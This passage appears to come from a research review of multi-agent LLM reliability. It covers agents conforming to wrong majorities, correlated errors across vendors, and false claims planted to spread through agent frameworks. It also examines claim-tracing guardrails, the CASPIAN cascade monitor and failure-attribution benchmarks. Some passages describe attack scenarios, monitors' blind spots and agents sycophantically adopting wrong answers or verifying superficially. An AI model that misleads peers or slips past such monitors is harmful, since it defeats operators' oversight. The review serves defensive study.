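In a second simulation, where each firm filled one post, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected models. The latest models' greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

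### Agents that follow a wrong majority

Agents that would make different errors on their own can still converge on the same answer once they see one another's answers. Researchers test this with versions of the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often repeated an obviously wrong answer after several actors had given it.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions, first alone and then after six scripted agents had answered. When the six agents gave a wrong answer, the largest model in each of five series got wrong, on average, 23.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The average rose to 31.3% when the agents had been right in earlier rounds before giving the wrong answer.

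Their highest figure, 47.2%, reflects distrust rather than conformity. In that test, the scripted agents were wrong in the early rounds and right in the last one, and the models rejected a correct answer that they had reached by themselves. This suggests that an agent might also ignore a sound warning from a checker that has raised several false alarms.

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of a majority from the effect of merely seeing wrong answers. It tested small open models from four families on factual questions that each model had answered correctly alone. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell steeply when every other participant gave the same wrong answer, but barely changed when the wrong answers varied at random. Models also conformed more when they had been less confident alone, and Llama-3-8B conformed more on harder subjects. A group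 is therefore likely to influence a model most on difficult or uncertain cases, where a company most needs a second opinion.

The remedies worked unevenly:

- **A dissenting agent.** Zhu and colleagues added a participant who gave a different wrong answer, and this reduced conformity, mostly in the models that were most prone to it. In Weng and colleagues' test with previously reliable agents, however, a single dissenter raised the losses of Qwen2-72B from about 30% to 39.9%.
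- **Reflection.** Asking the model to double-check its answer cut the losses of Llama3-70B in the same test from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised those of Qwen2-72B from 30.5% to 45.0%.
- **A shorter record.** Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence summarising it, which also reduced conformity.

Gradient Institute recommends all three techniques, but the Qwen2-72B results mean a company would have to test the first two on its own model.

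*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found lower rates of switching to a wrong answer. When 12 open models were shown the same wrong answer from seven peers, they switched to it 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when told to reason step by step first. The researchers then labelled the peers as belonging to the model's own group or another one, and in some runs added an ally who gave the correct answer. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "blue" and "green".

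| Wrong majority's group | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In Asch's experiments, one ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but in the experiments with models, an ally from the other group made models more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. In a team with several vendors' models, a correct objection from the one outsider could therefore make the others more likely to follow a wrong answer. Hiding which model wrote which message is a simple precaution. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the group effects.

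None of these experiments tests blind voting as a separate remedy, but their baseline is close to it, because the model first answers without seeing other agents' answers. Blind voting prevents conformity by design, but it also prevents agents from learning from one another. When Weng and colleagues' scripted agents gave the right answer, Qwen2-72B corrected its answers to 56% of the questions it had got wrong alone.

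### When discussion does better than a vote

Discussion is most useful when no agent has all the evidence. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent different clues, so a team usually had to pool them to find the answer. They also modelled when a correct minority can win over a wrong majority.

In the model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its disagreement with probability c and, if it does, adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Agents that state their views can change their minds when they see dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. A small correct minority grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the team can recover if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

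The researchers estimated these rates for nine language models in August and September 2026, with each team built on a single model. As predicted, discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold, both on the researchers' own task and on two of three others. When they forced agents to always follow the majority, the benefit of discussion nearly vanished. Forcing agents never to follow it helped only one of the four models tested.

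Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer and tended to share only evidence that supported their own view. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning halved conformity, but their models had the whole question and could work out the answer alone. Reasoning may help an agent resist conformity when it has enough information, while making a team worse at pooling what its members know.

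Longer discussions can reduce the differences that a designer built into a group of agents. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave different personas to 25 agents running on the same small model and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with a narrower spread of opinion than the same agents had when each wrote alone. Three prompting remedies mostly delayed this loss of diversity by about one round. The topics had no correct answers, so the experiment did not measure errors.

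### Does mixing vendors help?

Designers often recommend using models from several vendors to protect against shared errors. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with more than 20 agents, warns that if the agents share a model, apparent diversification could become "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models alongside ordinary calculation software.

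*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives similar advice and aims for 3.4 failures per million decisions by having agents vote. Its formula for the voting system's failure rate is ρp + (1 − ρ)q, where p is one agent's error rate, ρ is the correlation between agents' errors, and q is the failure rate when errors are independent. With p at 5%, the target requires ρ to be below 0.00007, even if q is zero. The paper's expression for the highest tolerable correlation has the wrong numerator, so it gives a value near 1. The nine judges' average correlation of 0.39 is thousands of times too high for this target.

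Diversity can realistically bring partial gains. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with the most varied set-up outperformed 16 identical ones, both in votes and in debates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises two studies of software written by AI. In one, by Ron and colleagues, a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, by Nogueira and colleagues, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently, and the result depended heavily on the choice of models.

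Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to choose good combinations of models in advance. They measured how differently 38 models from 20 providers write by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. They then selected teams of five whose writing differed most. On ten benchmarks, these teams gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable teams chosen at random. The random teams also mixed different models, so the difference shows the benefit of choosing a mixture well, not the benefit of mixing models.

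*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents that wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. Neither mixing models nor rerunning the agents with new random seeds noticeably reduced their convergence. In the hiring task, one biased agent spread its bias to others, and the bias persisted after the researchers removed that agent. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) found that a team can be too diverse, and that models trained on different subjects did not provide distinct expertise in those subjects.

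A second vendor can help with an outage at the first or with a misreading that only one model makes. It cannot correct errors in a price list or specification that every agent accepts, or errors common to the whole industry. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. If the models had equal error rates and their errors were independent, each would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is little better than guessing.

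Shared training data is a likely reason for shared errors, but these studies do not isolate its effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as explanations. However, correlations between forecasting errors exaggerate the problem. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three record the same large error without sharing any flaw.

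A checker that doesn't come from a language model may be more useful than another vendor's model. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired programs written by people with programs written by language models. These mixed pairs failed together less often than pairs from either source alone. In some groups, the AI-written program was less likely than usual to fail where the human-written one did. Human programmers also share mistakes, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a 1986 experiment, but these apparently aren't always the mistakes that language models make.

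### From exam questions to a working pipeline

Most of these measurements come from short questions with a fixed set of answers. Shared failure could be rarer in real work, where free text and calculated amounts allow more possible wrong answers. It could also be more common when agents rely on the same records and on one another's output. Tieman and Markou did not study agents that use tools or exchange messages, which they left for future work.

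In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a working pipeline. Their system finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, captures it as images and extracts the official hazard warnings. They ran the extraction step on three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and took a majority vote on each warning.

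On substances with several warnings, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs when used alone, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote across vendors failed in 1 of 70. Mixing vendors protected the system from its weaker models but did not improve on the best one. The researchers calculated that if the program that combines the votes failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

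The sample included only nine substances, each submitted ten times, and all of Gemini's failures came from one of them. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, they found no clear difference between the vote and the best model. They also gave the three models saved copies of the right pages, so an error at an earlier step could not mislead all three at once.

None of these experiments measures whether mixing models changes the failure rate of a whole pipeline in real use. An insurer could get part of the answer by running several candidate checkers on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and counting how many of the assessment agent's errors each one accepts. The best checker might be a less accurate model that makes its mistakes on different claims from the assessment agent.

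## Tests of structured handoffs, verification and monitoring

An insurer that adds a stricter form, a checker or a monitor to its claims desk needs to know how much the safeguard helps. Researchers have tested a handful of safeguards by comparing results with and without them. Some of the gains are large, but most of the best-known gain seems to come from something other than the handoff it is meant to support.

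### A structured handoff between three agents

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compares the same pipelines with and without a structured handoff. In each pipeline, a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result and can change it. Barrak filled the three roles with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations. The mistakes studied were ones the models themselves made while answering 673 multiple-choice questions: 127 on programming, 283 on formal logic and 263 from standardised exams.

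In the simple version, each agent received the question and the current answer and passed on a single letter. In the structured version, software validated each agent's output, put it in a consistent format and recorded every stage. The table gives accuracy without and with the structured handoff for five of the eight combinations.

| Planner, executor, critic | Programming | Exams | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
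| Claude, Claude, Claude | 61.4% → 97.6% | 89.0% → 89.7% | 79.6% → 79.5% |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 63.8% → 96.9% | 89.0% → 86.7% | 78.5% → 79.9% |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 71.7% → 98.4% | 91.3% → 92.4% | 78.5% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 73.2% → 89.0% | 57.4% → 77.2% | 71.5% → 71.4% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2% → 99.2% | 91.6% → 93.5% | 81.3% → 85.2% |

Across the 24 comparisons, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.3 percentage points to a gain of 36.2. Five of the eight combinations gained more than 15 points on programming, and the other three scored 98% or 99% either way. On logic, five combinations changed by less than 1.5 points, and the largest gain was 3.8 points, or about 11 questions.

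Most of the 36-point gain that Barrak cites as evidence that "structured handoffs prevent failure cascades" appears before any handoff. Claude answered 53.5% of the programming questions correctly when it worked alone with the basic prompt. As the planner, the first agent in the structured pipelines, it answered 96.1% correctly. GPT-4o likewise rose from 69.3% alone to 89.0% as planner. The cause could be the new role instructions, more room to reason, or a format that the scoring program could read more reliably. GPT-4o took a median of 0.7 seconds to answer alone, which suggests that it wrote little more than a single letter.

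Other combinations offer better evidence that the structured handoff helps. In the simple pipelines, accuracy on programming depended almost entirely on which model came last. It was 99% with Gemini, 72% to 73% with GPT-4o and 61% to 64% with Claude. The last agent seems to have replaced good answers from earlier agents with its own. Two pipelines began with Gemini, which is nearly always right on these questions, and ended with GPT-4o. With the structured handoff, accuracy in both rose from 71.7% to at least 98%. The structured version apparently kept right answers that the simple version lost, although GPT-4o also improved under the new instructions, which probably contributed to the gain.

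Barrak also measured how often agents turned a wrong answer from the previous stage into a right one (repair) or a right answer into a wrong one (harm). Repair rates ranged from 1.3% for Gemini as executor to 10.0% for Claude in the same role. Harm rates ranged from 0.25% to 1.9% and were highest for Claude as critic.

Barrak describes these percentages as totals over all experiments, but they appear to be shares of all exam questions, including those that were already right, because they then match whole numbers of questions exactly. Reading them as the share of errors corrected would make the later agents look almost useless. If they are shares of all questions, the planners made 377 errors across the eight exam pipelines. Later agents repaired 179 errors and changed 30 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 228 wrong answers, exactly the number that the published final accuracies imply.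 Executors and critics each fixed about 27% of the errors they received.

Repairs at that rate would keep even a long chain of agents fairly accurate. But Barrak's executor and critic could read the original question and solve it from scratch, which the payment agent at the claims desk cannot do.

The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and took up to 25 seconds per question. Gemini alone matched the best pipeline on programming and came within about 1.2 points of it on the other two question sets. For these questions, a company would have done better to buy the strongest model than to build a pipeline of weaker ones. Longer tasks might favour the pipeline, but multiple-choice questions cannot test that. All three models are also now old. Barrak's method of assigning blame requires the correct answers, which a working claims desk does not have.

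### Tracing each claim to its origin

Agents that write free text pass on many claims at once, so a record of which agent changed the final answer is not enough to find a false claim. Xie and colleagues, who modelled how falsehoods spread through a network, also built and tested a safeguard that tracks individual claims. They represent a system as a network with an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B's prompt includes A's output. They count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or its conclusion depends on it. Mentioning a claim in order to reject it does not count.

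Researchers looked for weaknesses in six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They put an outdated notice about a moved data source into one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Every agent did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth. The teams included agents assigned to review the work, but they did not reliably stop the spread.

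In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false notice given to the coordinator reached every agent. When a worker received it instead, it reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. A central coordinator can therefore limit the spread of a worker's error.

Xie and colleagues call the third weakness consensus inertia, meaning that a falsehood becomes harder to reverse as agents build on it. When they intervened at the second step, an average of 1.0 rounds of work were already contaminated, compared with 2.9 at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. A later correction therefore leaves more to clean up, but the count does not establish that agents resist correction. That would require measuring how often a correction succeeds at each step.

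These tests probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was part of the models' instructions, which developers train them to follow. When Xie and colleagues sent a plain false claim as a message, it reached the final product in no more than 12% of runs in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where the figure was 47%. Claims that looked official or urgent reached the final product in more than three quarters of runs in every framework except CrewAI.

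Their safeguard sits between the agents and intercepts each message. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record pass, and claims that contradict it do not.
3. The remaining claims are uncertain. The cheapest setting passes them on with a warning label, the middle setting checks only those from influential agents, and the strict setting checks them all against outside evidence.
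4. If a claim fails, the software returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of attempts it removes the claim, so that the work can continue.

The software records each claim's source and its links to other claims, so an investigator can trace a falsehood back to the agent that introduced it.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in three of the frameworks. Averaged over all conditions, the false claim stayed out of the final product in 89% of runs with the lightest setting, 93% with the middle one and 94% with the strict one. The lowest single result was 58%, for the lightest setting in LangGraph against claims that looked official. The averages include plain false claims, most of which would have stayed out even without the layer. In MetaGPT, where plain claims spread most, they reached the final product in about 21% of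 runs without the layer and in 0% to 4% with it.

The researchers then disabled parts of the layer to see which mattered. With no protection, 2% of runs in this test ended without the false claim. This rose only to 3% when the layer checked claims but did not block or return them, although this version used more computing than any other in the comparison. Monitoring that led to no action therefore had almost no benefit, at least in this design.

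Effective protection also required more tokens and time. Unprotected runs used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. Successful runs with the setting that used the fewest tokens averaged about 21,200 tokens and 150 seconds, while the strict setting needed 57,600 tokens and 218 seconds. The strict setting used nearly three times as many tokens to protect another 5% of runs.

The comparison with rival safeguards shows why a test should count finished work as well as blocked errors. A guardrail that accepted or rejected whole messages kept the false claim out of 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs ended with a usable product. Another guardrail, which restricted which agent could act next, kept the claim out of 76% of runs, and 16% ended with a usable product. With the new layer on the setting that used the fewest resources, 88% of runs produced a usable product without the false claim, compared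 with 32% when each agent was asked to review its own message before sending it.

Xie and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for runs without a planted claim, so the layer's effect on ordinary work is unclear. The small difference between 89% and 88% suggests that it rarely ruined a run, but all those runs contained something to block. The outside evidence came from a knowledge base the researchers built, with a language model as judge. An insurer would have to build its own knowledge base. The layer could catch a swapped policy number if the confirmed record linked the customer's name to the right policy. It would probably pass a misread clause if the judging model misread it in the same way.

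### Detecting a cascade while it happens

Checking every claim requires a source of truth. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by monitoring how agents influence one another, not whether what they write is correct. After each turn, the software estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history would predict. It does this for messages, shared memory, tools and runtime signals such as delays and errors.

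An alarm requires growing influence and increasingly close links between separate routes of influence. The pattern must also change suddenly, spread across several of the four channels or persist over several turns. This is meant to distinguish a cascade from a burst of normal teamwork, which may raise activity for a while without linking the agents so closely.

The tests used 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each run in four frameworks. CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks on average at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs. Detection ranged from 72% to 89% depending on the framework and the kind of attack. In the AutoGen framework, CASPIAN detected 87% of attacks, compared with 71% for a language model that read the complete log afterwards and 41% for one that judged each turn separately. CASPIAN added less than 1% to the running time.

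CASPIAN raised an alarm within five turns of the attack in 74% of cases. That may be quick enough for a long software project, but on a claims desk where four agents each act once, the payment goes out on the fourth turn, so an insurer would have to hold payments until the monitor had finished. The 5% false-positive rate does not apply to these live alarms, because Venkatesh and colleagues calculated it from the strongest signal in each complete run. The 74% figure comes from the rule that raises alarms during the run.

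The monitor needs access to all four channels. With messages alone, detection fell from 79% to 61%. A company whose agents work with a supplier's agents may see only the messages, because the supplier keeps its own memory and tool logs.

After an alarm, CASPIAN also identifies the agent where the trouble started. It was right in 73% to 86% of successful cascades across three of the frameworks. It correctly identified the whole route (the origin, the agent that amplified the problem and the agent that relayed it) in only 33% to 51% of cases.

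All the cascades in these tests came from attacks, so the results do not show how well CASPIAN detects accidental errors. It would probably miss the swapped policy number, because the agents exchange messages in the normal way and only the content is wrong. It is even less likely to detect four agents independently misreading a clause, since no agent influences another. Venkatesh and colleagues measured only detection, not how much damage a company would avoid by acting on the alarms.

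Better models may make monitoring more difficult. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

### Naming the agent and the step that failed

When a safeguard misses an error, an organisation has to find the cause to prevent the same failure from happening again. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines agent accuracy as how often a method names the right agent, and step accuracy as how often it names the exact step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

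*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by people and others generated automatically. Annotators marked the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. These labels are judgements, since nobody reran each system with the step corrected.

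*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) compared several methods on this benchmark. A language model that read the whole log at once named the right agent about 53% of the time but did worse than random guessing at naming the step. The paper's own method, ECHO, summarises the log in detail near the step in question and briefly elsewhere, gives the summary to several analysts with different instructions, and combines their votes. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which first reconstructs how the steps depend on one another. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracks each error to see whether an agent later repaired it.

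| Method on Who&When | Right agent, systems designed by people | Right step, systems designed by people | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Older model reads the whole log | 53% | 2% | 53% | 15% |
| ECHO | 68% | 27% | 67% | 27% |
| CHIEF, as its developers report | 78% | 29% | 77% | 52% |
| CHIEF, rerun by Qi and colleagues | not given | 19% | not given | 41% |
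| Claude Opus 4.6 reads the whole log | not given | 28% | not given | 47% |
| TrajDebug | not given | 22% | not given | 48% |

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. Claude Opus 4.6, with no special method, did about as well as the systems built for the task. The two results for CHIEF also differ by about ten points, possibly because Qi and colleagues ran it on a different model. The set from systems designed by people contains only 58 failures, so a ten-point gap there is about six failures.

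Qi and colleagues also tested the methods on a wider range of work, including customer service and long coding tasks. TrajDebug had the best average, naming the exact step in 34% of failures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 31% by reading the log directly. The task was much harder on long runs. On coding runs that averaged 120 steps, TrajDebug named the exact step in 24% of failures and CHIEF in 2%.

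Long runs are difficult partly because they contain so many errors. Annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or nearly eight per run, but only one error in each run was decisive. Agents later repaired 62% of the other errors, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained but did no harm. The repair rate could be higher in general, because this sample included only failed runs. The errors were largely ordinary ones that nobody had planted, so the figures support the view that agents often recover from small slips.

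*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) looks for the cause of errors in the handoffs between agents. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ends up in the final answer. Tracing the information to its source would lead back to the program, which made no mistake. BLADE therefore checks whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, and labels the error as new, inherited or repaired.

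In 1,228 failed runs, BLADE identified the exact step of failure 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log did. A map of dependencies alone gave mixed results, while checking how agents used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 points. Checking more handoffs did not reliably help, since on three sets of runs BLADE did at least as well by examining 13% to 23% of them as by examining them all.

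Even the best results are too inaccurate for some of the controls that organisations hope to use, such as restoring the last good state, which requires knowing when the error occurred. If a tool places the error too late, the restored version still contains it. Placing it too early gets rid of the error but loses some sound work, so a cautious operator could go back several steps further than the tool indicates. On the systems designed by people, and with the correct answer to the task available, ECHO came within five steps of the error 61% of the time.

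Diagnosing failures can also help prevent later ones. Qi and colleagues analysed an agent's failures on a third of a set of tasks and added the resulting advice to its instructions for the other two thirds. Success on those tasks rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across airline service, retail service and coding, or about ten more successes in 176 tasks. Advice from a simpler diagnosis gave almost no average gain. The sample is small, but the design is sound because the agent had not seen the test tasks before.

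### Human review

Monitors and diagnostic tools often pass difficult cases to people. Reid and colleagues warn that human oversight can saturate when agents produce more than people can examine in time to intervene. Barrak, Xie and colleagues, and Venkatesh and colleagues all tested systems without a human reviewer, so their results don't measure how often human reviewers catch errors.

A monitor's false-positive rate largely determines the reviewers' workload. Suppose the claims desk handles 10,000 claims a day, of which 10 contain a cascade. A monitor that detects 79% of cascades and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims would flag about 8 real cases and 500 false ones. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 25 hours of staff time a day. CASPIAN's tests do not reflect this workload because more than three quarters of the scenarios were attacks.

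A reviewer at this desk would see more than 60 false alarms for each real one, and might understandably start dismissing them, especially late in a shift. A reviewer may also trust the agents too much, and read a claim less carefully once three of them have approved it. Giving each reviewer fewer cases would help with fatigue but do little about over-trust. Hiding the agents' approvals until the reviewer has decided might reduce over-trust.

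People can find the source of a failure when they have enough time. Qi and colleagues had three annotators examine each of 486 failed runs. At least two of the three agreed on the decisive step in 98% of the customer-service runs and 92% of the coding runs, though agreement does not prove that they were right. The annotators also knew that each run had failed, whereas a reviewer at the claims desk has to decide whether anything is wrong.

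How easily errors are caught also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues note that software errors tend to surface quickly because programs can test the output, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. A reviewer could compare the name on a claim with the name on a policy in seconds, but to notice a misread clause they would have to read it and know how insurers apply it.

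Planting known errors in the reviewers' queue would measure how well review works at a particular company. The insurer could compare catch rates early and late in a shift, and with the agents' approvals visible or hidden. The planted errors should be rare and unannounced, because reviewers who expect a test will look harder. Some should be errors that every agent on the desk accepts, because only a person can stop those. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

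### How the safeguards compare

The table lists the main tests and the errors they covered. None of the tests isolated shared errors, although some of the naturally occurring errors may have been shared.

| Safeguard | Kind of test | Effect | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, traceable handoff (Barrak) | Same pipelines with and without it | From 2.3 points less accurate to 36.2 points more accurate, partly for other reasons | Natural |
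| Tracing and blocking claims (Xie and colleagues) | Three frameworks with a planted false claim | False claim absent from the final product in 89% to 94% of runs on average | Planted |
| Tracing claims without blocking them (Xie and colleagues) | Same layer with one part disabled | False claim absent in 3% of runs, against 2% with no protection | Planted |
| Agents review their own messages (Xie and colleagues) | Same frameworks and false claims | False claim absent in 32% of runs | Planted |
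| Monitoring influence between agents (Venkatesh and colleagues) | Attacks compared with harmless runs | 79% detected at a 5% false-positive rate; no test of stopping them | Planted |
| Naming the decisive step (Qi and colleagues) | Comparison with human annotations | Exact step right in 34% of failures | Mostly natural |
| Advice drawn from past failures (Qi and colleagues) | New tasks with and without the advice | Success up by 5.7 points on average | Natural |

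## Execution traces, production logs and incident registries

Researchers planted most of the errors in those tests. To study failures that nobody planted, others have read logs of test runs, bug reports from software projects, one operator's record of a live system, and public incident registries. The registries cover the widest range of real use but contain the least detail about each failure.

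### Labels for 1,642 test runs

An execution trace is the log of what every agent wrote and did during one run. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Six experts started without a fixed list of categories and read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They grouped the failures they found into 14 types, which became the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

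| Group | Share of failure labels | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

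Reid and colleagues cite an estimate, based on the second group, that roughly one in three failures comes from miscoordination. But the most common type in that group is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen when an agent works alone. Without that type, the group's share falls to about 19%. The two types closest to a failed handoff, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together make up less than 3% of the labels.

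None of the 14 types is a cascade or a shared cause. A cascade would appear in a trace as one agent's error followed by others that depend on it, but a count of labels does not preserve that order. At the claims desk, an annotator could label both the swapped policy number and the misread clause as incorrect verification, although only the swapped number spread from agent to agent.

Cemri and colleagues report an agreement of 0.88 between annotators, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The figure comes from 15 traces, which three annotators labelled five at a time, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the failures it found. Its overall agreement with them was 0.77 on the same scale, so the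 labels for the full set are somewhat less reliable than the 0.88 suggests.

A label also doesn't show why a run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares MAST labels in failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so step repetition, the most common failure type in MAST, may often be harmless. Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

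The seven systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These are benchmark results, not failure rates in business. Nearly half of the labelled traces (790) come from two versions of one programming test, and another 597 come from a single framework that answered mostly maths questions. Failure rates in business could be lower, because a company would pick tasks its agents do well, use newer models, and have staff who might catch some errors before they did harm. They could also be higher if the company gave its agents longer and messier work than any benchmark does.

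Cemri and colleagues also provide some evidence for verifying the final output against the original task, a control that Reid and colleagues recommend without citing a source. Many of the checking agents in the traces did only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. One chess program passed its reviews even though nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. The researchers modified ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, to check output against the task's overall aim, and task success rose by 15.6% with the same model. This result comes from one framework on one programming test, but it involves errors that the agents made themselves rather than errors planted by researchers.

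MAST probably misses some kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed traces into 26 detailed types. A sample of 50 traces was enough to find all the broad categories, but even 2,000 traces did not always include the rarest detailed types, such as sycophancy and poor sharing of information. Experiments on conformity suggest that agreeing with others can cause serious errors, so sycophancy either seldom caused failures in these runs or was hard for annotators to recognise.

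The agents studied for MAST also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some failures arise only when agents act for different parties and keep information private, and these have no equivalent in MAST. The claims desk would face this kind of failure when it deals with a builder's scheduling agent.

### Faults in the software around the agents

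Agents depend on ordinary code, which can also fail. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied faults that developers reported or fixed in 40 open-source projects for building and running agents. They sampled 385 items from 13,602 bug reports and code changes, and sorted the faults into 34 types.

Infrastructure accounted for 155 faults, such as incompatible software versions and badly handled errors. Another 86 concerned the agents' reasoning and control. Only six came from poor coordination of parallel work. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in outside software the projects relied on (21.9%).

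The first of these causes gives some support to structured handoffs. In one project, a program built web addresses for scientific papers from unchecked identifiers, and some of the addresses were invalid. Checking the identifiers' format at the handoff might have stopped the error. Errors that a format check can catch therefore seem common in real software.

Some tests for Microsoft's AutoGen framework began to fail after OpenAI changed its programming interface. A change like this in outside software can break agents at many companies at once, even if those agents never communicate.

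Shah and colleagues report that faults repeatedly spread across components, but their evidence is indirect. They gave each fault a type, a symptom and a root cause, then used an algorithm to find labels that often occurred together. Failed logins, for instance, were strongly associated with code that mishandled expired access tokens. Such associations can help a developer guess where to look. But the algorithm did not trace any fault from one component to the next, and they state that the associations do not establish causes.

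The study is closer to practice than a benchmark because people ran into these faults while building or using software. However, 234 of the 385 faults came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. Bug reports also don't show how many users a bug affected. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered, though some wanted more on coordination between agents.

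In 47 cases, the fault was in how software handled failures. Some programs suppressed an error message and carried on. One database tool, for example, did not report errors that occurred during deletions. An organisation that relies on error messages to monitor its agents would miss failures like these.

### Twenty-two failures that set off no alarm

*MAESTRO* (2026) found in its tests that faulty multi-agent runs often finish without any clear error signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in a live system, Wu's own AI assistant. About 40 scheduled jobs gather information, call language models and send summaries to Wu, so the system resembles a pipeline more than a team of agents in conversation. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks, but its indicators stayed green during the failures.

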